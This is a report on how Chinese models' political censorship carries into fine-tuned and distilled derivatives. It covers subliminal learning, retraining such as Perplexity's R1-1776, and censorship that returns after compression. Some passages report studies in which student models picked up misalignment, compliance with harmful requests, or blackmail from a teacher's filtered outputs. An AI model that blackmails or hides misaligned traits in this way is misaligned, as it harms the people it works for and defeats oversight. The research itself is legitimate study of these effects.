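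In June 2024, the programmer Simon Willison passed on an early tester's finding that some of the Dolphin models, which are fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2, showed little or no sign of the original's censorship. This was an informal check of an old model, but it agrees with the Japanese results that models built on Chinese ones do not always inherit their refusals.

### SEA-LION and other adapted models

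Singapore's government supports SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. One version is built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The China Media Project tested it and found that it repeated Chinese propaganda in some languages but not others. The project's report doesn't name the languages or give any rates, so the result shows the problem exists but not how common it is.

Like SEA-LION, the original Qwen3 gives different political answers in different languages. In the same set of tests, it aggressively defended China's actions in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when asked in Thai and Hindi. SEA-LION may have kept this pattern from Qwen3, or its developers may have trained it more heavily in some languages and overwritten Qwen's political answers in those. To find out, someone would have to put the same questions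 to both models in every language and compare the answers.

The testers used a compressed copy of SEA-LION, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory. They warn that compression sometimes brings censorship back in retrained models, so the full-size version might censor less.

The Qwen version also matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, but it followed the official line on Tibet and religious freedom. Qwen3 refused to answer some questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. A company that moves its product from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 may therefore end up with a more censored model even if it repeats the same training.

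The company Zetrix built NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, on DeepSeek's V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff. In English, NurAI gave a balanced answer about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When the testers misspelled "its" as "it's", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. The testers conclude that V3's original behaviour remains beneath the adaptation and that unusual input can bring it out. But a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so a convincing test would need many questions with and without the typo.

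Developers who adapt Chinese models can add censorship of their own. A university in the United Arab Emirates built K2-Think on Qwen2.5. When the China Media Project asked K2-Think about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, it gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable. The Jamestown Foundation cites another China Media Project finding, that a Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen3 repeats Chinese narratives and also softens criticism of Uganda's government.

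The Ugandan developers may have wanted that, or their local training text may have been deferential. Training a model to protect one government may also make it more protective of others, much as the student in the Taiwan experiment began to censor other subjects. Nobody appears to have determined which explanation applies to the Ugandan model. Comparing it with a similar chatbot built on Llama and trained on the same Ugandan text would help.

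### Composer 2 and the argument in Washington

Outside developers now appear to build more products on Chinese open models than on American ones, according to Stanford HAI, though it notes that adoption is hard to measure. Some of those products come from well-known American companies. In March 2026, critics attacked Cursor for using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its coding model Composer 2. Semafor reports the criticism but doesn't include any measurement of how Composer 2 answers political questions.

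Tests of a related model give some idea of what Cursor might have inherited. The China Media Project asked Kimi-K2-Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, the same questions in two settings. The open-weight version, without internet access, kept close to the official line on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's international website could search the web, and it gave balanced answers to some of the questions, using material from Human Rights Watch and other foreign organisations. The testers think the search results probably made the difference. A company that builds on the weights gets the model without search, and has to add its own search tool if it wants answers more like the website's.

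A coding assistant rarely has to explain Taiwan's democracy, but it does write text that other people will read. For example, when it fills a menu with the world's countries, it either includes Taiwan or leaves it out, and if it includes Taiwan, it has to use some name for it. It is reasonable to check this output because Ozerov found that some models insert official terms for Taiwan into routine work, and a programmer may not read a list of 200 names closely.

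Semafor describes a debate inside the Trump administration over how to handle the risk from Chinese open models. According to Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's founder, officials worry less about the models refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square than about heavy use gradually drawing American society towards Beijing's worldview. Officials also fear backdoors that could extract information from users, although nobody has produced solid evidence of any.

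Jane Horvath, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn and formerly Apple's chief privacy officer, questioned whether banning the models makes sense. "These are raw materials. It's software," she told Semafor. Her comment implies that a buyer can change the model and should answer for the finished product.

Horvath was commenting on the CTGT study, in which the student started from American weights and learned only about finance from DeepSeek. That is good news for companies that distil a narrow skill, but it doesn't settle the matter for Composer 2, which started from Moonshot's weights. The four Japanese models are a closer comparison. Two no longer refused, while the other two still repeated official positions. This suggests that buyers can change what they inherit, but that ordinary further training doesn't reliably do so.

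Buyers also have to know what to look for. Qwen2.5 would have passed the usual check, a question about Tiananmen Square, because it answers that question, but it follows the official line on Tibet. The China Media Project tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and models built on them, and found some official guidance in all ten. It argues that most developers lack the time, money and knowledge of China to remove this guidance.

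Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially retrains a model counts as its provider and takes on heavier duties than one that merely deploys it. The report for the Psychological Defence Agency points out that this gives companies a reason to leave a Chinese model as it is. The licences of many Chinese models also do not require a company to disclose what its product is built on, so a customer may have no reason to test for Chinese censorship. The report recommends making that disclosure compulsory in the EU.

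## Transfer through training data with no political content

A company that uses a Chinese model as a teacher can search the teacher's answers for Taiwan, Tiananmen and similar subjects and delete them before training a student. The search has to be thorough, since ten of R1's answers about Taiwan, mixed into 1,000 reasoning examples, were enough to make a student censor most questions on the subject. Even a perfect search might not be enough, because a student can pick up a teacher's trait from training data with no visible connection to it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

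### Owls and number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with owls in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls, then had it write sequences of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They removed every reply that broke a strict format, leaving only numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal much more often than the original did, and more often than a copy trained on numbers the model wrote without the instruction.

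The experiment also worked with other animals, with trees, and with code or written reasoning instead of the numbers. In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it generally tended to give harmful answers. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct result and contained nothing objectionable, but the student still became misaligned.

Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the traits in the training data, either by reading many examples themselves or by having language models search for them. If a censored teacher's answers about cooking passed on its censorship in this way, neither a keyword filter nor a human reviewer could identify which answers to delete.

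The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers caution that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that more complex ones need further research. Censorship is much more complex, because a censored model has to treat one government's sensitive subjects differently from everyone else's.

### What one training step does

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. If the teacher and the student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

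A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Both models start from the weights θ₀. The teacher's developer trains it on some trait, such as evasive answers about Taiwan, which changes its weights by a small amount d. This change lowers a loss L, which is small when the trait is strong. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic. J is a table of how much each output on those prompts changes when each weight changes slightly, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. To shrink the squared difference, gradient descent changes the student's weights by:

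s = α Jᵀ J d

Here α is the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

d · s = α ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. Since d is a direction in which L falls, the student's L also falls or stays the same. The usual loss for language models adds a weighting between Jᵀ and J, but this doesn't change the sign of the result.

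For example, suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its evasiveness about Taiwan is a + b, and its output on an arithmetic prompt is a. Training the teacher to be evasive raises both weights to 0.1, which raises its evasiveness to 0.2 and, as a side effect, its arithmetic output to 0.1. If a student starts with the same weights and learns only to match the teacher's arithmetic output, its a rises to 0.1 and its b stays at 0. The student's evasiveness therefore rises to 0.1, half the teacher's, even though it was never trained on a prompt about Taiwan.

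The push can also be zero. If the arithmetic output were a − b, the teacher's training would not have changed it, and the student would have nothing to learn from. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found something close to this in image classifiers. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. About 41% of the confusion passed to the student in a small, simple network, but almost none did in convolutional networks, a common design for images. Even when the two models share starting weights, a narrow training task may expose very little of what the teacher has learned elsewhere.

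The theorem covers a single small step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) measured the push towards the teacher's skill over a whole training run. The teacher had learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student was trained only to copy three extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. It could then identify 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The push was positive in 78% of the steps but extremely weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Removing this push from every step reduced accuracy to 10%, although the student still copied the three outputs as well as before.

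That would be an attractive remedy for censorship, but the developer would have to measure the trait throughout training. A developer with enough graded political questions to do this could also train the student on good answers to them.

### Teachers and students from different families

A different model may use its weights differently. Suppose the student's evasiveness in the two-weight example were b − a. The same arithmetic lesson would then lower it to −0.1, making the student less evasive. The theorem does not guarantee transfer in such cases, and Cloud and colleagues usually found none. Numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano passed on its favourite animal to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

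*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a student model can pick up a preference for owls from an odd pattern in its teacher's numbers only if that preference would produce the same pattern with the student's own weights.

Newer experiments show that this barrier is not absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment thousands of times with small base models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the runs in which the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the student's probability of naming that animal in those runs.

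| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights therefore help a great deal but are not necessary. Transfer between different models was more dependable with on-policy distillation, where the teacher only rates text the student wrote. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities for animal names were part of the training signal, and transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed those names from the signal. A developer who uses this method with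 a censored teacher would have to check the probabilities as well as the text.

The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters when training adjusted a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA that takes less computing power, but not when it adjusted all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it with full training, though in a much smaller model. LoRA is widely used, so this disagreement makes little difference to most companies.

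A company can easily meet the condition of shared weights without noticing. It might start from a Qwen base model to avoid the censorship in Alibaba's assistant, then have that assistant write the training answers because its answers are cheap and fluent. The assistant was made by training the base model further, so the teacher and the student share their starting weights. A large Qwen model teaching a small one doesn't meet the condition, because models of different sizes can't have the same weights.

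*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a teacher's changed behavior passes to a student that starts as the same model. The researchers suppressed the teacher's refusals of harmful requests by altering its internal activity as it wrote, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained the original model on the answers. Their transfer ratio divides the change in the student by the change in the teacher, so 0 means no transfer and 1 means full transfer. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers, which gives a ratio of 0.61. The highest ratio for Llama 2 was 0.32.

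Refusal is much more similar to censorship than a fondness for owls is. However, the students here became more willing to answer, and refusals added to a teacher might be easier or harder to pass on.

### Deleting prompts and answering them again

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied three traits that Gemini models pass on through example answers. The first was date confusion, in which a model doubts that the year is 2026. The second was blackmail in a contrived test where the model could use compromising information. The third was negative emotion, such as despair after a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong.

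The student was Gemini 3 Flash before its assistant training, and the 10,000 prompts came from the data for the American open model Olmo 3. Copies of the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to these prompts showed date confusion and blackmail. Both behaviors were largely absent in copies trained on the original Olmo answers or on new answers from two Chinese teacher models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have made the difference.

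The researchers then looked for the answers responsible for each trait. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the competing answers mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect on date confusion, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed it. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 cases that involved role-play. A student trained on Gemini's answers for only the relevant prompts, and on Olmo's for the rest, still picked up the trait.

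Deleting the prompts about dates probably fails because the student then has no examples of how to handle a date, so it generalises from Gemini's other answers. Having a different teacher answer those prompts gives the student examples of the desired behaviour. Switching teachers barely changed negative emotion, however, which fell when the researchers changed the prompts.

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different starting weights, which counts against subliminal learning in the strict sense. The researchers discuss other explanations, including that some answers might show a trait too faintly for a filter to catch, or that the student might infer what kind of assistant would write such answers and adopt that assistant's other habits. Their evidence doesn't settle the question. When they mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail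 transferred more easily, increasing when only 89 of the 10,000 answers came from Gemini, all of them on safety prompts that one of the teachers had refused.

### Censorship from 20,000 ordinary answers

In July 2026 an independent researcher tried the same approach with Chinese censorship. The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which refuses to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs or repeats state media claims about them. It answered 20,000 general prompts, again from the Olmo 3 data. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the whole set for content that would be sensitive in China and flagged four items, which the researcher removed.

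The student was the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Qwen3.5's base version already gives censored answers, so a Qwen base model would have been a poor choice. The researcher then asked the student 90 questions from a published test set on subjects that Chinese models censor. Gemini 3 Flash compared each answer with a list of documented facts and counted how many the answer actively denied.

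| Model | Documented facts denied |
|---|---|
| Llama base model before training | About 1% |
| Llama trained on Qwen's general answers | About 35% |
| The same data plus 660 China prompts answered by Qwen | 48% |
| The same data plus 660 China prompts answered by an honest teacher | About 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, the teacher | About 44% |

Training closed 34 points of the 43-point gap between the untrained student and the teacher, or 79%. Measuring from the untrained base model may overstate this share, since that model hadn't yet learned to answer questions properly. Measuring from 5%, which is close to the rate for honest comparison models, gives 30 of 39 points, or 77%. Both shares exceed the highest that Konig and colleagues found, 61%, even though their teachers and students shared all their weights, while this teacher and student came from different companies.

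With Qwen's answers to the 660 China prompts, the student's denial rate was four points higher than its teacher's, a difference that could be chance on 90 questions. With answers to the same prompts from Google's Gemma 3, only about 9% of the original gap remained. The 660 prompts made up 3.2% of the combined data, and China's annotation standard recommends at least 3% for safety items. It may therefore take about the same small share of data to add political censorship to a model as to remove it.

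This remedy is far cheaper for a developer than throwing away the teacher's other 20,000 answers. But the 660 prompts and the test questions were about China, so the result doesn't show whether the student also became more honest on subjects the new prompts left out.

The same researcher found a similar pattern for blackmail. An Nvidia Nemotron model's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26% after training on 20,000 answers from Google's Gemma 4. Deleting the role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with a Qwen model's answers lowered it to 9%.

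### What could have carried it

Subliminal learning through matching weights is an unlikely explanation, because Llama and Qwen have different starting weights. Tang and colleagues found some transfer despite such differences, but the typical gain between their two model families was 2.5 points, compared with 34 here. However, full prose answers may transfer more than lists of numbers do.

The filter may also have been too narrow. It looked for content that is sensitive in China, so a question about a protest in France or the powers of a president could have passed. If Qwen's answers to such questions consistently favored the authorities, Llama could have learned the same bias and applied it to China. Researchers working on a follow-up have suggested that this general political content may be the cause, but no results appear to be public yet. Their suggestion fits the earlier experiment in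 which a student trained on censored answers about Taiwan also began to censor other subjects.

A simple check would be to remove everything about politics, government and history from the 20,000 prompts and train Llama again. If the denials stopped, general political content would be a likely cause. If they continued, the result would be harder to interpret, because the Gemini experiments show that a trait can persist even after the prompts that carry it are deleted. The researcher would also need to train a version that keeps the prompts on politics, government and history but uses new answers from an honest teacher.

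DeepSeek's own Llama students censored almost none of the prompts that R1 censors, which seems to contradict this result. But that test would have missed a fluent answer denying that any protesters died. The students' teacher may also have been less censored than the released R1, since it wrote the training samples before R1's final round of reinforcement learning. Asking those students the 90 questions would show which explanation is right.

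The Llama experiment also has weaknesses. It used one small student and one teacher, with reasoning switched off, and a single language model counted the denials. A model with 3 billion parameters stores less information about Chinese history than a large one, so it may be easier to train to deny a fact it has only partly learned.

### The finance test

CTGT's finance study, also from July 2026, came to the opposite conclusion. The student was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and the teacher was DeepSeek's V4 Flash. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, written by CTGT's founder under the name cgorlla, describes a test of 152 matched pairs of questions, which the company has published as LineageEval. One question in each pair concerns China and the other a comparable subject elsewhere. For example, the Great Leap Forward is paired with the Holodomor, the famine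 in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models from different companies scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores.

DeepSeek scored an average of 45.45 points lower on the Chinese questions than on the questions paired with them. According to cgorlla, every student ended up within 1 point of its starting model.

*AI Model Distillation Safety*, an article from the security company Penligent, gives slightly different figures. It puts the gap at 0.43 points for the original GPT-OSS model and −1.39 for the student taught by DeepSeek. That is a change of 1.8 points rather than less than 1, but in the opposite direction from the teacher. By the measure used for the Llama student, the share transferred would be about −4%, which is effectively zero.

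DeepSeek had very little opportunity to pass anything on. When the student made a mistake in a finance problem, DeepSeek wrote a short hint for that point in the solution. The student then continued on its own, and training used only about the next 100 tokens it wrote. Penligent lists 176 of these examples and 181 complete solutions. The 176 examples would total fewer than 18,000 tokens if each were used once. None of the material touched on subjects that are sensitive in China. The study compared this student with another that had written its own hints, and the two were about equally good at finance.

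Readers of the announcement objected that nobody should expect training on finance problems to transfer censorship. The founder agreed, but replied that the debate in Washington needed data and that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one. The study should reassure a bank that wants help with option pricing, but it provides little evidence about the risk to a company that trains a general chatbot on answers written by DeepSeek.

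CTGT also has a commercial interest in the question, because it sells distilled models. Its founder told Semafor that fear of inherited censorship has made financial firms hesitant to use models based on Chinese ones. The models CTGT sells do not use Chinese teachers, which makes the conflict of interest less direct. The company has released its questions, scoring rules and recorded answers, so outsiders can check the scores. Penligent points out that CTGT has not released the weights of the students in the main comparison, so nobody else can test them on a full set of new questions.

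### A Qwen model that thinks it is Claude

Another 2026 experiment separated a teacher's style from its political positions. Researchers had several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, answer about 1,000 everyday questions. They deleted every answer that named a model or an AI company, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. Many of the students began to identify as their teacher. Qwen3.5-397B called itself Claude in 40% of its answers, compared with 4% after training on human answers to the same questions.

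The probable cause is the students' pretraining data. The web contains a lot of text by well-known AI models, often labelled as such, so a student that learns to write like Claude also becomes more likely to use Claude's name. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost vanished in two of three models.

They then asked the Qwen model 20 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, five times each. Although the model had taken on Claude's name and manner from training on its answers, it still often asserted the Chinese government's position, which Claude almost never did. For example, it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, whereas Claude hedged all five times.

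This weakens one possible explanation of the Llama result, that the student first takes on the identity of a Chinese assistant and then behaves like one. A model's identity can evidently change without its politics changing too. Training on answers from DeepSeek's V3 also had little effect on what the students called themselves, and a Llama model from 2024 is unlikely to have been trained on much text labelled as Qwen's. But the researchers trained only one copy of each student, and the new answers had to overcome firm political training in Qwen that the Llama base model did not have.

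### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Qwen to Llama | DeepSeek to GPT-OSS | Claude to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 3B base model | 120B assistant | 397B assistant |
| Teacher's contribution | Full answers to 20,000 general prompts | Hints on a few hundred finance problems | Full answers to about 1,000 everyday questions |
| Measure | Documented facts denied | Gap between Chinese and foreign questions | Position taken on China |
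| Political transfer | About 79% of the gap | None | None |

The type of student is probably a large part of the explanation. A base model has not yet learned how an assistant should answer a question about Xinjiang, so it has to extrapolate from whatever its teacher wrote. GPT-OSS and Qwen had already learned this, and nothing in their new training data contradicted it. The identity experiment supports this explanation, because two of the base models tested took on a teacher's name much more readily than the assistant versions of the same models. But assistant training does not fully protect a model, since the Nemotron model that learned to blackmail from Gemma's answers was already an assistant.

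Nemotron also learned from 20,000 answers on a broad range of topics, so the amount and variety of data probably matter too. General prompts include questions about history, ethics and public life, where a teacher's habits are more likely to appear than in a discounted cash flow analysis. The students in the finance study also learned mostly from their own text, so even a large set of hints might transfer less than the same number of complete answers.

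The choice of measure could also explain some of the difference. The Llama test had no matching questions about other countries, so it can't distinguish censorship about China from a general tendency to deny unpleasant facts. If the student also denied 25% of comparable facts about, say, Turkey or the United States, a paired test like CTGT's would show a gap of 10 points instead of 35. Running the LineageEval questions on the Llama student would check this with little effort.

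The three experiments differed in several factors at once, so their results can't show how much each factor contributes. Training GPT-OSS on Qwen's 20,000 full answers would test whether a model already trained as an assistant resists broad data. Training the Llama base model on the finance hints would test whether a narrow subject is safe even for a student without that prior training. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese family such as Qwen, where shared weights could add to the effect. All these tests should also be run in Chinese. In a side test to the Llama experiment, MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, was surprisingly honest in English but far more censored in Chinese.

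Until this is tested, it is safest to assume that the risk grows with the share of a student model's general behaviour that comes from its teacher. A company that teaches an existing assistant one technical skill would face little risk. If a company instead builds its assistant from a base model and a Chinese teacher model's answers, it should add honest answers on political subjects to the training data, even if its filter removes nothing.

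The existing Olmo 3 models could be used to test this on a larger scale. According to Google DeepMind, the answers in Olmo 3's original fine-tuning data came from a mixture of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The base model is American, so comparing it with the finished model on questions about China would show whether training on answers from two Chinese models changed its political answers.

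## Removing the censorship by further training

A developer can retrain a censored model on frank answers to the questions it avoids. The American AI search company Perplexity did this with R1 and released the result, R1-1776, in February 2025. On the download page for the weights, *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises a model without Communist Party censorship that gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". Later tests mostly confirm that R1-1776 answers the questions R1 avoids, but they give less reason to call its answers accurate or unbiased.

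### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity had human experts list about 300 topics that the Communist Party censors. It used the list to build a classifier that recognises the topics in several languages, then ran the classifier on its users' prompts and kept those flagged with high confidence. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, the company used only prompts whose writers had agreed to their use in training, and removed any that contained personal information. This left 40,000 prompts, about 60 times the 660 honest answers that corrected the small Llama student.

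The high threshold probably favoured openly political questions. A request for travel advice about the Great Wall, which DeepSeek has also refused, is unlikely to have reached the training data.

Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on prompts paired with factual answers, each preceded by reasoning in R1's usual style. R1 tends to leave its reasoning blank when it censors an answer, so the new examples replaced both the blank reasoning and the official statements. Perplexity said good answers were among the hardest things to find. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose where it got them.

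The company then tested the model on more than 1,000 prompts in several languages. People and AI judges rated how often each model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports these results:

| Model | Censored answers |
|---|---|
| R1 | About 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 5% |
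| o3-mini | About 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1-1776 | 0% |

V3's 73% is far above the 13% that Naseh and colleagues measured. The prompts were different, and Perplexity's judges also counted sanitised answers, so its test covers at least some soft censorship. Perplexity's summary of the test does not define "sanitised", so it is unclear how much.

A result of zero in 1,000 also does not rule out a low rate of censorship. A model that censored 0.3% of such prompts would still produce this result about one time in twenty.

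Perplexity also checked whether R1-1776 had kept R1's other abilities. On tests of general knowledge, reading and mathematics, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point, except on AIME 2024, where R1-1776 scored 79.8% and R1 scored 80.96%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so that gap is about a third of a problem. All four public tests are in English.

One of the company's examples shows why a customer with no interest in Chinese politics might want the retrained model. As eWeek describes it, the question was how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of Nvidia, the American chip company. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction. R1-1776 analysed the risks to Nvidia, including Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks. Its answer is more useful to an investor, although nobody can check the accuracy of such a forecast.

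### Accuracy compared with the original R1

Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's API to send R1-1776 the 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors. R1-1776 refused none of them and gave no template answers. The topics did not come from Perplexity's list, so the retraining evidently works beyond the company's own test.

They then compared the quality of R1-1776's answers with the original R1's. To get R1 to answer, they made it write out some reasoning first. R1 then answered 97.86% of the prompts in full, with no change to its weights. It still censored the other 215, usually after reasoning about the question.

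The comparison used 600 prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, judged which of the two answers to each prompt was more factually accurate. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer 58.2% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5% of the time.

Chance is unlikely to explain these margins. If the judges had guessed, R1's share would usually have fallen within about four points of 50%. Something in R1's answers made both judges prefer them, but the percentages do not show how large the difference in accuracy was. Suppose o3 found a clear error in a quarter of R1-1776's answers and none in R1's, and guessed whenever it found no error. R1 would win that quarter and half of the rest, for a total of 62.5%. It would also score 62.5% if both models made mistakes in every answer and R1's were less serious 62.5% of the time.

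The judges may also have been wrong. The researchers do not describe giving them any sources to check, so the judges probably relied on what they had learned in training, which is a weak basis for judging claims about little-known dissidents. Because both judges come from OpenAI, they may have the same preferences and gaps in knowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies. AI judges can also favour an answer for its length, style or position in the prompt.

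A judge that scores accuracy may even reward soft censorship, because an account of the 1989 protests that leaves out the deaths cannot get the death toll wrong. The China Media Project (2025) found that the original R1 model withheld certain facts, avoided sensitive terms and dismissed critical facts as "bias".

But some of the errors in R1-1776's answers are real. One prompt asked about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin's work and how it helped inspire discussion of intellectual freedom. R1-1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 pointed out that he was neither. R1 correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, mentioned that he founded the China Democracy Party, and said that he had signed Charter 08, not written it.

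Both of R1-1776's mistakes connect Qin to events that are better known abroad than his own work. One example is not enough to establish why, but this might be a habit the model learned from its new training data. If many of the 40,000 answers dealt with Tiananmen and Charter 08, the model could have started to mention them whenever a question was about a dissident, much as R1 brings up sacred territory in questions about Taiwan. The reference answers may also have contained details that R1 did not know, which could have taught it to supply details whether it knew them or not.

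Naseh and colleagues conclude that the retraining may have harmed accuracy. Researchers could test this by having people check each claim in both models' answers against published sources, counting missing facts as well as false ones. They should also check answers on other subjects. If R1-1776 also makes more mistakes about French history, the retraining probably did general damage, but if it makes more mistakes only about China, the new answers used in the retraining are the more likely cause.

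### Censorship that returned at lower precision

A fixed set of test prompts can miss subjects that its writers did not think of. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that searches for subjects that a model refuses to discuss. It gets the model to name sensitive subjects, tests each with six requests and records the subject as refused if the model declines at least three. It then uses the refused subjects to find more. On a small version of Tülu 3, whose safety training data is public, the program found more than 80% of the 36 kinds of request that the developers had trained the model to refuse.

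The researchers ran the program on a smaller R1-1776 with 70 billion parameters, a retrained version of the largest Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. With each weight stored in the usual 16 bits, the model refused none of the groups of politically sensitive topics. At 8 bits per weight, it refused ten of them, including human rights, Covid-19, censorship, and a group covering Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model reasoned about the question and described the pro-democracy protests, while the 8-bit model left its reasoning blank and gave R1's standard refusal.

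Rager and colleagues found that Perplexity's API censored answers much as the 8-bit model did. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to them that the API ran a compressed version of the model, although the company had tested the uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship through the same API, but they probably collected their answers after the fix, because they used GPT-4.1 as a judge and OpenAI released that model on 14 April.

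Compression is common because it saves a lot of memory. The full R1-1776 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or half that at 8. Hugging Face lists 12 compressed versions of it. People who download one of these can't assume that Perplexity's 0% result applies to their copy.

Rager and colleagues do not explain why the censorship came back. Compression may have cancelled part of the retraining by rounding the weights, but rounding adds noise to the retraining and does not simply undo it. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so compression moves each weight to the nearest one available. Suppose these values are 0.01 apart. If the retraining changed a weight from 0.502 to 0.504, both numbers round to 0.50 and the change disappears. If it changed another weight from 0.504 to 0.506, rounding turns this into a jump from 0.50 to 0.51. Over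 billions of weights, the exaggerated changes roughly make up for the lost ones.

Noise alone would not produce R1's exact refusal, complete with blank reasoning. The retrained weights must still have contained that response, with a probability too low for it to appear in tests. For illustration, suppose the retraining reduced the chance of a refusal on a Tiananmen question from 95% to 0.1%. A test of 1,000 such questions would then have a better than one in three chance of finding no refusals. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the reduction is from 2.9 to −6.9. If rounding during compression happened to raise the log-odds by 7, the chance of a refusal would return to about 52%.

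On this reading, the retraining made the frank answer far more likely than the censored one but did not erase the censored one. This fits Lin's point that fine-tuning is not a removable filter. Perplexity's fine-tuning further changed weights that DeepSeek had already trained to censor.

The evidence comes from one compressed copy of the smaller model and from the API, so a fault in the compression is also possible. Researchers could test this by compressing the model in several ways and measuring the probability of blank reasoning at each level of precision. A gradual rise as precision falls would suggest that the old behaviour had always been close to returning, while a jump with only one method would suggest a fault in that method.

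The result also raises doubts about the very low censorship rates measured in DeepSeek's distilled models. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama student often refused politically sensitive requests, while Naseh and colleagues found that it censored only 0.15% of their prompts. The methods differ, because Rager and colleagues' search program has the model write the test requests itself and also counts a refusal to write them. The two teams may also have run the model at different precisions. If they did, the distilled models could have inherited more censorship than those rates suggest.

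### Requests in Chinese

In an early test, a developer who goes by xlr8harder gave R1-1776 and other models 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government, such as an essay on censorship under the Great Firewall. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article from March 2025, reports that R1-1776 refused many of the requests in Chinese. The developer suspected that the retraining had not fully carried over from one language to another, partly because Chinese training text contains so little criticism of the government.

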